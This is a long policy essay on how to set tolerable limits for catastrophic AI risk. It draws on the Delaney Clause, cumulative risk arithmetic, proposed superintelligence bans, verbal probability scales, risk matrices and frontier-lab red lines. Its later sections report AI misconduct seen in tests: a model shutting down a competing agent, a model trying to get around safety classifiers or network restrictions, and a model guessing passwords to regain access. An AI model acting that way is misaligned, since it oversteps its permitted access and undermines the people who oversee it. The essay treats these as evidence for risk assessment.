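Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under ideal conditions. Hansson replies that nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to risk would reach an agreement. Aaronson might accept a 2% chance of catastrophe in exchange for answers to the greatest questions, while Russell thinks people would accept about 1 in 100 million a year. It isn't clear what ideal conditions would reconcile these views.

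Häggström thinks AI companies need democratic consent from the whole population. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and wrote in August 2025 that neither condition had been met. He thinks the companies need this consent even if there is no catastrophe, because their plans would transform work and the rest of society.

Voters in one country can't consent for the rest of the world, and the United States has about 4% of the world's population. Even in a worldwide vote, the majority would be imposing the risk on a minority. If 60% of people voted in favour, 3.2 billion would be exposed against their will. Collective consent therefore still needs something like Hansson's condition that the people exposed get a fair share of the benefits.

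Russell was blunter at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said governments were letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and called this a "total dereliction of duty" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). He blamed governments because he believes the heads of the main AI companies want to stop but can't do so alone, since their competitors would overtake them and their investors would remove them.

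One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 1 in 6 chance of firing, which is within the range of estimates that people in the industry have given for an AI disaster. Nozick's forced game would be unacceptable even with more chambers, because it has too little value to justify the risk. But Russell seems to think the odds matter, since he has suggested a limit. AI companies could reply that their work is more like a railway than a game, because it may cure diseases and make people richer. But they would profit from that judgement, so somebody else should make it.

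### What this means for a numeric limit

A developer that states no number still exposes people to the risk, so the objection about consent applies to it too. People who believe that imposing any risk of death without consent violates a right have to reject all thresholds, including implicit ones, and would also have to give up driving. If they make an exception for very small risks, they need a threshold themselves.

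For everyone else, the number alone can't settle whether the risk is permissible. Hansson would also need to know who benefits and whether the arrangement is fair. An ex ante contractualist would need to know what people stand to lose if the developer holds the model back, and an ex post contractualist how the deaths might be distributed.

The last of these matters for any regulator that borrows a limit from another industry. The common limit is a 1 in a million chance of death per year for any one person. If an AI regulator applied it to a danger that would kill everyone at once, it would permit a yearly extinction risk a hundred times higher than Russell thinks people would accept. The regulator would therefore need a separate limit for the chance of many people dying together.

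Governments that seek voters' consent to the risk from AI have a reason to publish numbers. A surgeon who asks for a patient's consent should say roughly how likely the patient is to die, and a government that asked voters to accept an unspecified risk would be leaving out the same information. Voters would also need a reliable estimate of the actual risk to judge whether developers were staying within the published limit.

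## Should the tolerance for catastrophe be zero?

A voter who trusted neither the government's limit nor the developers' estimates might prefer a simpler rule that nobody may take any risk of catastrophe. A zero tolerance could require the probability of catastrophe to be zero, or it could ban an activity that might cause one.

Everything people do carries some risk of catastrophe. Häggström points out that even crossing a street could start a chain of events ending in global disaster, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. Requiring zero risk would therefore forbid everything, as would a strict right against risk. But people can obey a ban on an activity, such as training a model above a certain size, and inspectors can check that they do. Some risk would remain, because somebody might train such a model in secret, or a smaller one might turn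 out to be dangerous.

The United States has had a ban of this kind in its food law since 1958.

### The Delaney Clause

In the 1950s the US Food and Drug Administration allowed small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Congressman James Delaney said this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked", according to *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a decision of the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court. Under the clause named after him, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress passed almost identical wording for colour additives in 1960.

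*Public Citizen v. Young*, a 1987 D.C. Circuit decision, explains the thinking behind the colour clause. Health secretary Arthur Flemming told Congress that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a cancer-causing substance. FDA scientists would therefore judge whether a dye caused cancer, but could not allow even a small amount of one that did. Flemming added that people already took in some carcinogens unavoidably, which made it more important not to add others on purpose. He promised to ask Congress for the power to set tolerances once there was a sound scientific basis for them.

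Scientific advances soon made the rule apply to more substances. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, describes how better chemical analysis increased the number of substances the FDA had to regulate as additives. For example, any bottle releases minute amounts of its material into the drink inside, and a sensitive enough instrument can detect them. Toxicologists were also testing more chemicals with better methods. By the cosmetics industry's count, the number of known human carcinogens rose from four in 1958 to 37 in 1978, when scientists also knew of more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals.

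A related provision allows farmers to give animals a carcinogenic drug if approved methods detect no residue of it in the meat. But a new method may detect a residue in the same meat where an old one found nothing. *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection*, an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, refers to residues at or above the "no residue" level, so in practice "no residue" had come to mean an amount.

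The FDA looked for ways to soften the rule. In 1984 a court let it approve a dye that contained a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in animals. Cooper's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* traces how a series of steps from the early 1970s made the agency more confident in using quantitative risk assessment. Cooper and Merrill had both been the FDA's chief counsel.

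In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to be at most 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. The FDA said any lifetime risk below one in a million was small enough for an exception.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued and won. The judges agreed that the risks were trivial, assuming the estimates were right. They cited an industry comparison in which eating one peanut every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk if each peanut contains the permitted amount of aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. But they concluded "with some reluctance" that Congress had left no room for an exception.

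A risk that is trivial for one person can still add up across a country. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans alive at the time had used the red dye at the assumed rate, the worst-case estimate implies about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, compared with about 0.01 for the orange dye. The FDA's proposed cut-off would have allowed up to 240 cancers for each dye.

The judges thought Congress might have chosen an absolute rule because it was alarmed about cancer, saw little value in dyes and could change the rule if it proved mistaken. Delaney had said that colours had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". By the break-even formula, B/(B + L), the tolerable risk is zero when the benefit B is zero, so his position was consistent with weighing risks against benefits. A ban on superintelligence is harder to defend this way because developers expect enormous benefits from the technology.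 Supporters of a ban have to dispute those benefits, show that people could get them from safer AI, or argue that the danger outweighs them.

### What the clause achieved, and what it got wrong

The clause's main advantage was that people outside government could enforce it without proving that a risk was large. Public Citizen could rely on the FDA's own finding that the dye caused cancer in animals, and didn't have to show that the true risk was higher than 1 in 19 billion. A similar rule for AI would avoid much of the difficulty of checking estimates of rare catastrophes.

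The rule also gave officials less reason to produce a low risk estimate, but still a reason to reinterpret its terms. After Public Citizen sued, the FDA published notices arguing that a dye could cause cancer in animals without "inducing" it in the legal sense. The judges rejected this argument too.

It is harder to say how many cancers the clause prevented. The clause did not cover the many carcinogens that occur naturally in food, and Merrill reports that researchers had come to blame man-made chemicals less.

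Zero tolerance could even make people less safe. The D.C. Circuit gave the example of a manufacturer that replaces a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million with a dye that is toxic in some other way and has a risk of 1 in 10 million. The law would allow this because it set a flexible standard for every danger except cancer. As far as the judges could tell, nobody had pointed this out to Congress.

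Pesticides raised the same problem. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed four pesticides as carcinogens but left them in use because it considered the risk negligible. The EPA generally defined a negligible risk as at most one in a million over a lifetime, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. The Ninth Circuit overruled the agency in 1992, holding that Congress had banned carcinogenic additives "regardless of the degree of risk involved".

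The clause mainly affected pesticides that became more concentrated when food was processed. A farmer might be allowed to use a pesticide on tomatoes sold raw but not on tomatoes for processing. The EPA objected that the clause might remove safer pesticides while leaving riskier ones on the market because they did not concentrate. After the Supreme Court let the ruling stand, officials said at least 32 pesticides might have to be withdrawn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. But losing the four in the case may not have hurt farmers much. A spokesman for the California Farm Bureau told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that farmers could probably find substitutes.

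Both courts said that only Congress could change the rule. Cross recounts in *The Consequences of Consensus* that Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause in August 1996. Regulators would instead require a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, which permits some risk without specifying how much.

Congress left the clause in place for dyes, including Red No. 3, which gives sweets and cakes a cherry colour. The FDA stopped allowing this dye in cosmetics in 1990 because it had caused thyroid tumours in rats, but an older approval for food and medicines remained. In 2022 a group of organisations petitioned the agency to withdraw that approval. One of them, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2024), later complained that the FDA had missed its legal deadline for ruling on a dye it had itself deemed a carcinogen.

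The FDA granted the petition in January 2025, although it concluded that Red No. 3 met the ordinary safety standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm (Federal Register, 2025). The tumours had appeared in male rats on high doses, and the FDA (2025) explained that the dye causes them in a way that does not occur in humans. The highest human intake it estimated was about 1/140 of a dose that had no harmful effect on the rats' thyroid hormones. But the agency had to withdraw the approval "as a matter of law". It gave manufacturers until January 2027 to remove the dye from food and until January 2028 to remove it from medicines.

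So the clause forced regulators to ban a dye they considered harmless, but only 35 years after they had found that it caused cancer in rats. If the dye had been dangerous, people would have kept eating it for those 35 years under a rule that supposedly allowed no risk.

### Does accepting a risk once lead to extinction?

Nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction, whereas Congress could correct its mistakes about pesticides. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this to argue for a tolerance of zero. In its account, if people accept a risk of extinction whenever someone offers a good enough reason, they will keep doing so until extinction happens. They therefore have to refuse at some point, and they have to do it now, because if they can always put it off, they never will.

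The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each release of a new model has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In Häggström's example, where p is 2%, this chance reaches 50.7% at the 35th release. A lower limit only postpones the point at which it passes one half:

| Risk per release | Releases until catastrophe is more likely than not |
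|---|---|
| 2% | 35 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |
| 1 in a million | about 693,000 |

If every release carries the same nonzero chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe approaches 100% as the number of releases grows. This is a decisive objection to setting a constant risk limit per release without also limiting the number of releases. AI companies release new models every few months, so at 1% or 2% per release the danger would become serious within years.

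A regulator who rejects a constant limit could set a cumulative budget for all releases instead of choosing zero. If the releases' individual risks add up to no more than 2%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is also at most 2%, however many releases there are. Divided equally among 35 releases, this budget would allow each a risk of about 1 in 1,750.

A regulator could also lower the limit with every release. If the first release may carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and each later one half as much as the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2%. If the limits fell more slowly, as 1%, 1/2%, 1/3% and so on, their sum would grow without end and a catastrophe would eventually become almost certain. But it would take around 10³⁰ releases for the chance to reach one half, so even these limits would be strict enough in practice.

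The formula also assumes that the risks of different releases are independent, which may be wrong. Suppose the 2% is the chance that a training method shared by all the models is fatally flawed. If it is flawed, the first release causes a catastrophe, and if it is sound, none of them does. The risk from all 35 releases is then still 2%. Successive models share some dangers and add others, so the total probably lies between 2% and the formula's 50.7%. A budget based on the sum of the risks is safe whether or not the risks are independent, but it may be stricter than necessary when the dangers are shared.

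All developers would have to share the budget, and somebody would have to divide it among them. Once they had used it up, they could make no further releases, so the budget would become a ban. The LessWrong post implies that people would then find a reason to raise the budget. They might, but politicians under the same pressure could also repeal an outright ban.

A commenter on the post questions whether the gambles would continue. Developers may hope that advanced AI, if they succeed in building it, will make the world robustly safe, so that nobody needs to take such a risk again. Accepting a 10% risk once would then not commit anyone to accepting it repeatedly. But the developers would need good evidence that their AI would end the danger rather than be followed by a more powerful model with its own risks.

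### The calls for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. The full text, in the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, sets two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". One signatory explained in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

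According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among them, so the idea appeals to people who agree on little else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also want to stop the development of superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building it with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. This argument doesn't depend on zero tolerance, because if extinction is nearly certain, even a 50% limit on the risk of extinction would rule out building it.

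In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others also address readers who think the danger is smaller. They write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Like Russell, they argue that the risk is far above any reasonable limit. Someone who believes that imposing the risk violates people's rights could support the same ban even if the odds of extinction were much lower.

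Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check each country's compliance by tracking chips and checking what they were used for, without estimating the probability of extinction.

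But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce especially dangerous abilities, so they propose a low limit, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Better algorithms would let developers build more capable models within that limit, so the agreement would also restrict research on algorithms. Without that restriction, a fixed limit would prevent less as AI research improved, unlike the Delaney Clause, which covered more substances as chemistry improved. Some people would instead prohibit particular abilities, often called red lines.

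### Risks on both sides

A ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk from AI but might leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. According to Häggström, Aaronson defends his 2% partly by arguing that AI might save humanity from those dangers. The LessWrong post accepts this as an exception to its argument, since building AI would be justified if it reduced the total risk of extinction.

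Whether banning superintelligence would lower the total risk of extinction depends on how large the other extinction risks are. Suppose that building superintelligence today has a 5% chance of causing extinction but would otherwise end all other extinction risks. A 30-year ban would give researchers time to reduce that 5% to 1%, but the other risks would continue during the ban. If they amount to 0.01% a year, the ban reduces the total risk to about 1.3%. At 0.1% a year, the total with the ban is about 3.9%, so the ban is still slightly safer. At 0.2% a year, the total is about 6.8%, and the ban makes extinction more likely.

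One commenter on the post thinks that the risk of extinction from anything other than AI is vanishingly small for at least several decades. Other catastrophes might set civilisation back for millennia, but they would probably leave survivors. If that is right, other dangers are a weak argument against a long ban, at least for someone mainly concerned about extinction.

The post also makes an exception for avoiding a fate worse than extinction, such as permanent worldwide tyranny. Some people in American AI companies fear that China would use AI to take over the world if the United States stopped developing it. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the present race creates more. They also acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI and end the United States' technological lead.

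A strong argument against a ban in one country is that developers elsewhere might continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A short delay might still help if researchers used it well, but the more careful developers might lose their lead. Scher and colleagues conclude that the ban has to cover every country.

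### When could a ban end?

In a survey quoted by a commenter on plex's (2025) forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, about 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until a standard of proof had been met, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. This suggests that many people would support a conditional ban, but they could still disagree about what would count as proof that superintelligence is safe.

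The October 2025 statement also leaves open whether the tolerance for catastrophe should be zero. If "safely" means that the probability of catastrophe is zero, scientists can never honestly agree that the condition has been met, and the ban is permanent. If it allows some risk, they need to agree on how much. One scientist might accept a 1% chance of extinction and another only one in a million. Both could sign the statement today, but they might disagree about lifting the ban.

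The Delaney Clause had no test for lifting its ban either, although Flemming had said who should decide. Congress took 38 years to replace the rule for pesticides, and still hadn't replaced it for dyes when the FDA had to withdraw Red No. 3. A long delay is tolerable when the ban only deprives people of a food colouring. A ban on superintelligence could leave people without cures for diseases if it lasted too long, but lifting it too early could kill everyone. A government could reasonably impose a ban while nobody can produce a trustworthy estimate of the risk, but to lift it, the government would have to decide how low such an estimate must be.

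## Can words, risk matrices or red lines replace numbers?

A government that wanted to lift a ban on superintelligence could announce that the risk of catastrophe must first be "very low". Scientists who disagree about how low the risk must be could all support that wording, because each could take "very low" to mean their own figure.

The CIA ran into this problem in March 1951, when its Board of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the board meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant. One said about 20 to 80,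 another 80 to 20, and the rest were somewhere in between.

He and a colleague responded with a table of what each phrase should mean:

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 |

Their first attempt had eleven phrases, but they decided the evidence behind most intelligence estimates could not support such fine distinctions. Even the shorter version was hard to use consistently. Sherman Kent listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", yet told readers that it meant about 25%. Some of his colleagues welcomed the table, others laughed at it, and the CIA never adopted it as a fixed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement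 about "probable" and much disagreement about other terms.

An AI developer could not use this table unchanged. Its lowest category is centred on 7%, so a company could say that its model would "almost certainly not" cause a catastrophe even if it thought the chance was 1 in 14.

### Printing the range beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which 223 volunteers read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability each one conveyed. Typical answers for "very likely" were well below 90%, even among people who had the panel's definitions in front of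 them. Answers also varied with people's politics and their beliefs about climate change.

Budescu and colleagues later repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the word in each sentence, people's interpretations moved closer to the official definitions, but a gap remained.

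If people read AI companies' terms in the same way, they will take "very low" to mean a higher probability than the company has in mind. People who distrust the company may assume an even higher one. A definition in an appendix would probably not help much, since the volunteers who had the panel's table still misread its terms. The company would have to print the numeric range every time it used the term, which would mean publishing numbers.

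### How much accuracy do words lose?

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found that numerical forecasts consistently became less accurate when rounded to verbal categories. The study tested an argument intelligence analysts have often made for using words, which is that their numbers would be arbitrary. It used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament in which people gave numerical probabilities for political events around the world, and replaced each one with a value representing the verbal category it fell into. Accuracy fell even with the categories American intelligence analysts are told to use, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

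This is good evidence that a careful forecaster's 65% contains information that "likely" does not. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophes. A standard way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Stating q when the true probability is p worsens the average score by (q − p)². Saying 70% when the truth is 60% worsens it by 0.01. Saying 1 in 1,000 when the truth is one in a million worsens it by only about 0.000001, although the estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand. A tournament could run for decades without showing whether anyone can tell these two risks apart.

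Experts on AI catastrophe may not be able to estimate its probability precisely enough for numbers to be more informative than words. Tournament forecasters could learn from their mistakes because their questions soon resolved, but nobody has had such feedback about loss of control. If an expert's "1 in 1,000" could as easily have been "1 in 100,000", replacing it with a word loses no information.

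Ordinary verbal scales would hide differences that experts can see. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. Britain's nuclear regulator uses limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, which both fall in that category, so an inspector using only the IPCC's terms might describe an unacceptable reactor and a broadly acceptable one in the same words. A scale for AI would need several terms for probabilities below 1%, and ordinary English has no agreed words for them.

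### What goes wrong in a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid that rates risks by categories of likelihood and severity. A developer might mark a cyberattack as "likely" and "moderate", then find the rating "medium" in the cell where the two meet. Many organisations use such grids because people can fill them in without estimating a probability.

Cox (2008) examined their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Take the simplest possible grid, with probability and loss each measured from 0 to 1 and cut at 0.5. A risk above 0.5 on both scales is rated high, a risk above 0.5 on one of them is medium, and the rest are low. Now compare two risks:

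- **Risk A** has a probability of 0.45 and a loss of 0.95. It is rated medium, and its expected loss is 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43.
- **Risk B** has a probability of 0.55 and a loss of 0.55. It is rated high, and its expected loss is 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30.

A company that dealt with the high rating first would spend its money on the smaller risk.

The errors get worse when the more probable harms are the less severe ones. Suppose the probability and loss of every risk on a company's list add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.35 and a loss of 0.40 is rated low, though its expected loss is 0.14. One with a probability of 0.10 and a loss of 0.65 is rated medium, though its expected loss is only 0.065. Every medium risk on this list is smaller than every low one, so the company would do better choosing at random than using the matrix. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. AI risks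 plausibly have this pattern to some degree, since AI-assisted fraud is common and an AI-assisted pandemic would be rare and far worse.

Cox also showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. Most of the other pairs get the same rating, or either risk could be the larger one.

Another of his results matters for extinction. The lowest likelihood category usually extends down to zero, so the cell that pairs it with "catastrophic" harm includes arbitrarily small risks. If the designers colour that cell red, some red risks will be smaller than some green ones. If they don't, a 1-in-200 chance of extinction may get the same middling colour as a one-in-a-trillion chance. They can solve this only by splitting the category, which means choosing a probability.

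Most of these faults shrink if each category covers a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the lowest category has a lower limit. The categories on each axis can be numbered in order, and a risk's score is the sum of its two numbers. Two risks whose scores differ by 2 or more are always ranked correctly. If the scores differ by 1, the lower-scored risk may be the larger one, but by no more than a factor of ten. That is accurate enough for deciding which of forty hazards to study first. But people need rough probabilities to fill in such a grid, so they still have to make the estimates they wanted a matrix to avoid.

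### How a red line works without a probability

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels without using probabilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a "High" capability significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "Critical" one presents a meaningful risk of an entirely new way. For biological weapons, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It is Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

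Experts can test whether a novice gets further with the model than without it, and they don't need to estimate how many terrorists there are. The fixed 2021 baseline is also a good choice because it stops small improvements from adding up unnoticed, which can happen when a company compares each model only with its rivals' latest models.

A company can apply such a rule even when it can't tell whether a model has crossed the line. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 discusses a threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, so it treats Opus 5 as though it does and applies the safeguards. A company with a numeric tolerance could be just as cautious when its risk estimate is equally uncertain, but it would first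 need to make that estimate.

It is then unclear how well the safeguards must work. OpenAI promises that its safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If one company's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous attempts and another's stop 99.99%, the first company lets through a thousand times as many, yet both could claim to have minimised the risk sufficiently. For Opus 5, Anthropic judges the remaining risk of a catastrophe from known kinds of weapons to be "low but still not negligible". The capability threshold determined which safeguards the model needed, but somebody still had to decide that this remaining risk was acceptable.

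The definition of a red line can also include probability. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply it strictly, Google would need to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm.

A stricter red line would forbid a capability regardless of safeguards. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want limits that lead companies to refuse some releases. They treat intolerable-risk thresholds as closely related to red lines, and describe them as measurable points at which specific dangerous scenarios "become possible". Read literally, that would forbid a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of enabling such a scenario, so in practice someone has to decide what probability is too high. Newman and colleagues recommend wide safety margins to allow for uncertainty. Their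 thresholds would also cover harms such as discrimination, for which a yearly probability of disaster makes little sense.

Developers can build in such a margin without calculating one. Google reported in March 2025 that a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks. It thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards. The warning gave Google time to prepare, although Google had chosen both thresholds and judged for itself whether the model had crossed them.

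### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned models in words, and its wording changed during 2026. In February Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 taking actions that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, as very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rates the risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In July Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same rating as Mythos Preview.

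Three weeks later, on 14 August, the company published a general assessment of its models that raised the rating to "low". ITmedia's *Anthropic Raises Its Frontier AI Risk Rating by One Level* attributes the change to how models behaved in tests, including one in which Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, repeats the new rating and cites the August assessment. Because Anthropic changed the rating before Opus 5.5 came out, the difference between the July and September cards doesn't show that Opus 5.5 was the more dangerous model.

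Anthropic also described the event it was rating differently each time. In July it referred to "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned models substantially enable, and in September to "catastrophic harm". Every catastrophe is presumably also significantly harmful, so catastrophic harm can't be the more probable of the two. If the ratings are probabilities on one scale, going from "very low" for the broader event in July to "low" for the narrower one in September implies a clear rise in estimated probability. But "risk" often combines probability with severity, so "low" might partly reflect how bad a catastrophe would be.

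The Opus 5 card attaches no probability to "very low". When Anthropic used the phrase in 2025, it explained that the models did not pose "a significant risk" of contributing significantly to later catastrophes, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). That explanation still leaves readers to guess what "significant" means.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August assessment, builds its case from further graded words. It argues that models are "unlikely" to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment which runs through a model's behaviour and which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose a catastrophe of this kind requires a covert model, hidden misalignment and a failure of mitigation, and treat these as independent. One reader might use Sherman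 Kent's figures for the first two, 25% and 7%, and put the chance that mitigation fails at 40%. Another might read the same words as 5%, 0.1% and 20%:

0.25 × 0.07 × 0.40 = 0.7%

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.001%

The two readers' totals differ by a factor of 700, although both used the words correctly. The first total would be well above a limit of 1 in 10,000, and the second would be well below it.

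Readers can still learn from the ratings that Anthropic thinks the risk rose with Mythos Preview and had risen again by August, and that it was willing to say so publicly. They can't tell whether the risk rose from one in a million to two in a million or from 1% to 5%, or how much more it may grow before the label changes. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the danger keeps rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment, while people take the absence of a disaster as reassurance. An unchanged "very low" could reassure them in the same way if they overlook the "but higher than" that follows it.

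A single word also has to convey both how large the risk is and how sure the company is about it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the assessment, notes that the rating for automated research stayed at "low" but with noticeably less confidence, partly because models had become too capable for the best tests. With a numeric range, Anthropic could have shown this loss of confidence by raising the upper end and keeping the central estimate the same.

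### The case for words

Anthropic does publish figures for things it can count. In the Opus 5 card, it reports that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. It has no comparable record for calculating the chance of a catastrophe, and a defender of words would say it is right not to pretend that it does. One of Sherman Kent's colleagues likewise accused him of giving language "a bogus precision" with his table.

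Sherman Kent accepted part of this argument. He wrote that analysts can say only that some important events are neither certain nor impossible. He wanted them to call such an event "possible", without adding "barely" or "distinctly", so that readers would know to prepare for it but wouldn't think anyone had estimated the odds. For loss of control, "possible" may be more honest than either "very low" or 1 in 100,000. Unlike "possible", Anthropic's "very low" ranks the risk below "low", so the company is claiming to know something about its size.

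Words can also explain the reasons for a judgement, so readers can dispute them, which a bare figure of 1 in 100,000 wouldn't allow. When a test version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service, it tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic considers such incidents a minor concern because the model was trying to finish its assigned task, not pursuing aims of its own. A reader could object that a model willing to guess passwords for a user might do worse for other reasons.

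Outsiders can review this kind of reasoning too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

But a developer can publish a range along with its reasons, as the climate panel does, so that readers can see how much the reasons are meant to prove. Suppose Anthropic defined "very low" as a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 and "low" as anything from there to 1 in 1,000. Critics could then ask whether the behaviour seen in tests justified moving from one range to the other. If the company can't defend any range, it could say only that a catastrophe is "possible", but it would then need a rule for whether it may release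 a model when nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is.

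## What do climate temperature targets show about numeric ceilings?

A rule could cap something people can measure and leave the probability of disaster unstated. Governments have tried this with climate change by agreeing on how warm the world may get, rather than on an acceptable probability that an ice sheet collapses. Their first limit was 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and in 2015 they added the aim of 1.5°C.

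### How two degrees became the limit

The economist William Nordhaus may have been the first to suggest the 2°C figure. In papers from the 1970s, he remarked in passing that temperatures more than 2 or 3°C above those of the time would take the climate outside anything observed for several hundred thousand years, as Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) recounts. The world had already warmed a little by then, so his 2°C was slightly higher than today's limit.

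In 1990 the Stockholm Environment Institute considered several possible limits, including limits on sea-level rise and the concentration of carbon dioxide. It suggested limiting warming to 2°C but warned that warming beyond 1°C might cause rapid and unpredictable damage to ecosystems. The UN climate convention of 1992 committed governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define "dangerous".

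The German Advisory Council on Global Change (1995) derived a "tolerance window" for the climate from the greatest stress it thought people and nature could bear, then worked out which emissions would keep the world inside that window. Its principles were the "preservation of Creation" and the "prevention of excessive costs", according to Climática's *1.5 and 2°C*. The top of the window was 1.3°C above the 1995 temperature, or 2°C above pre-industrial levels. The council's vice-president, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, helped persuade Germany's environment minister, Angela Merkel. In 1996 she and the EU's other environment ministers declared that warming should not exceed 2°C.

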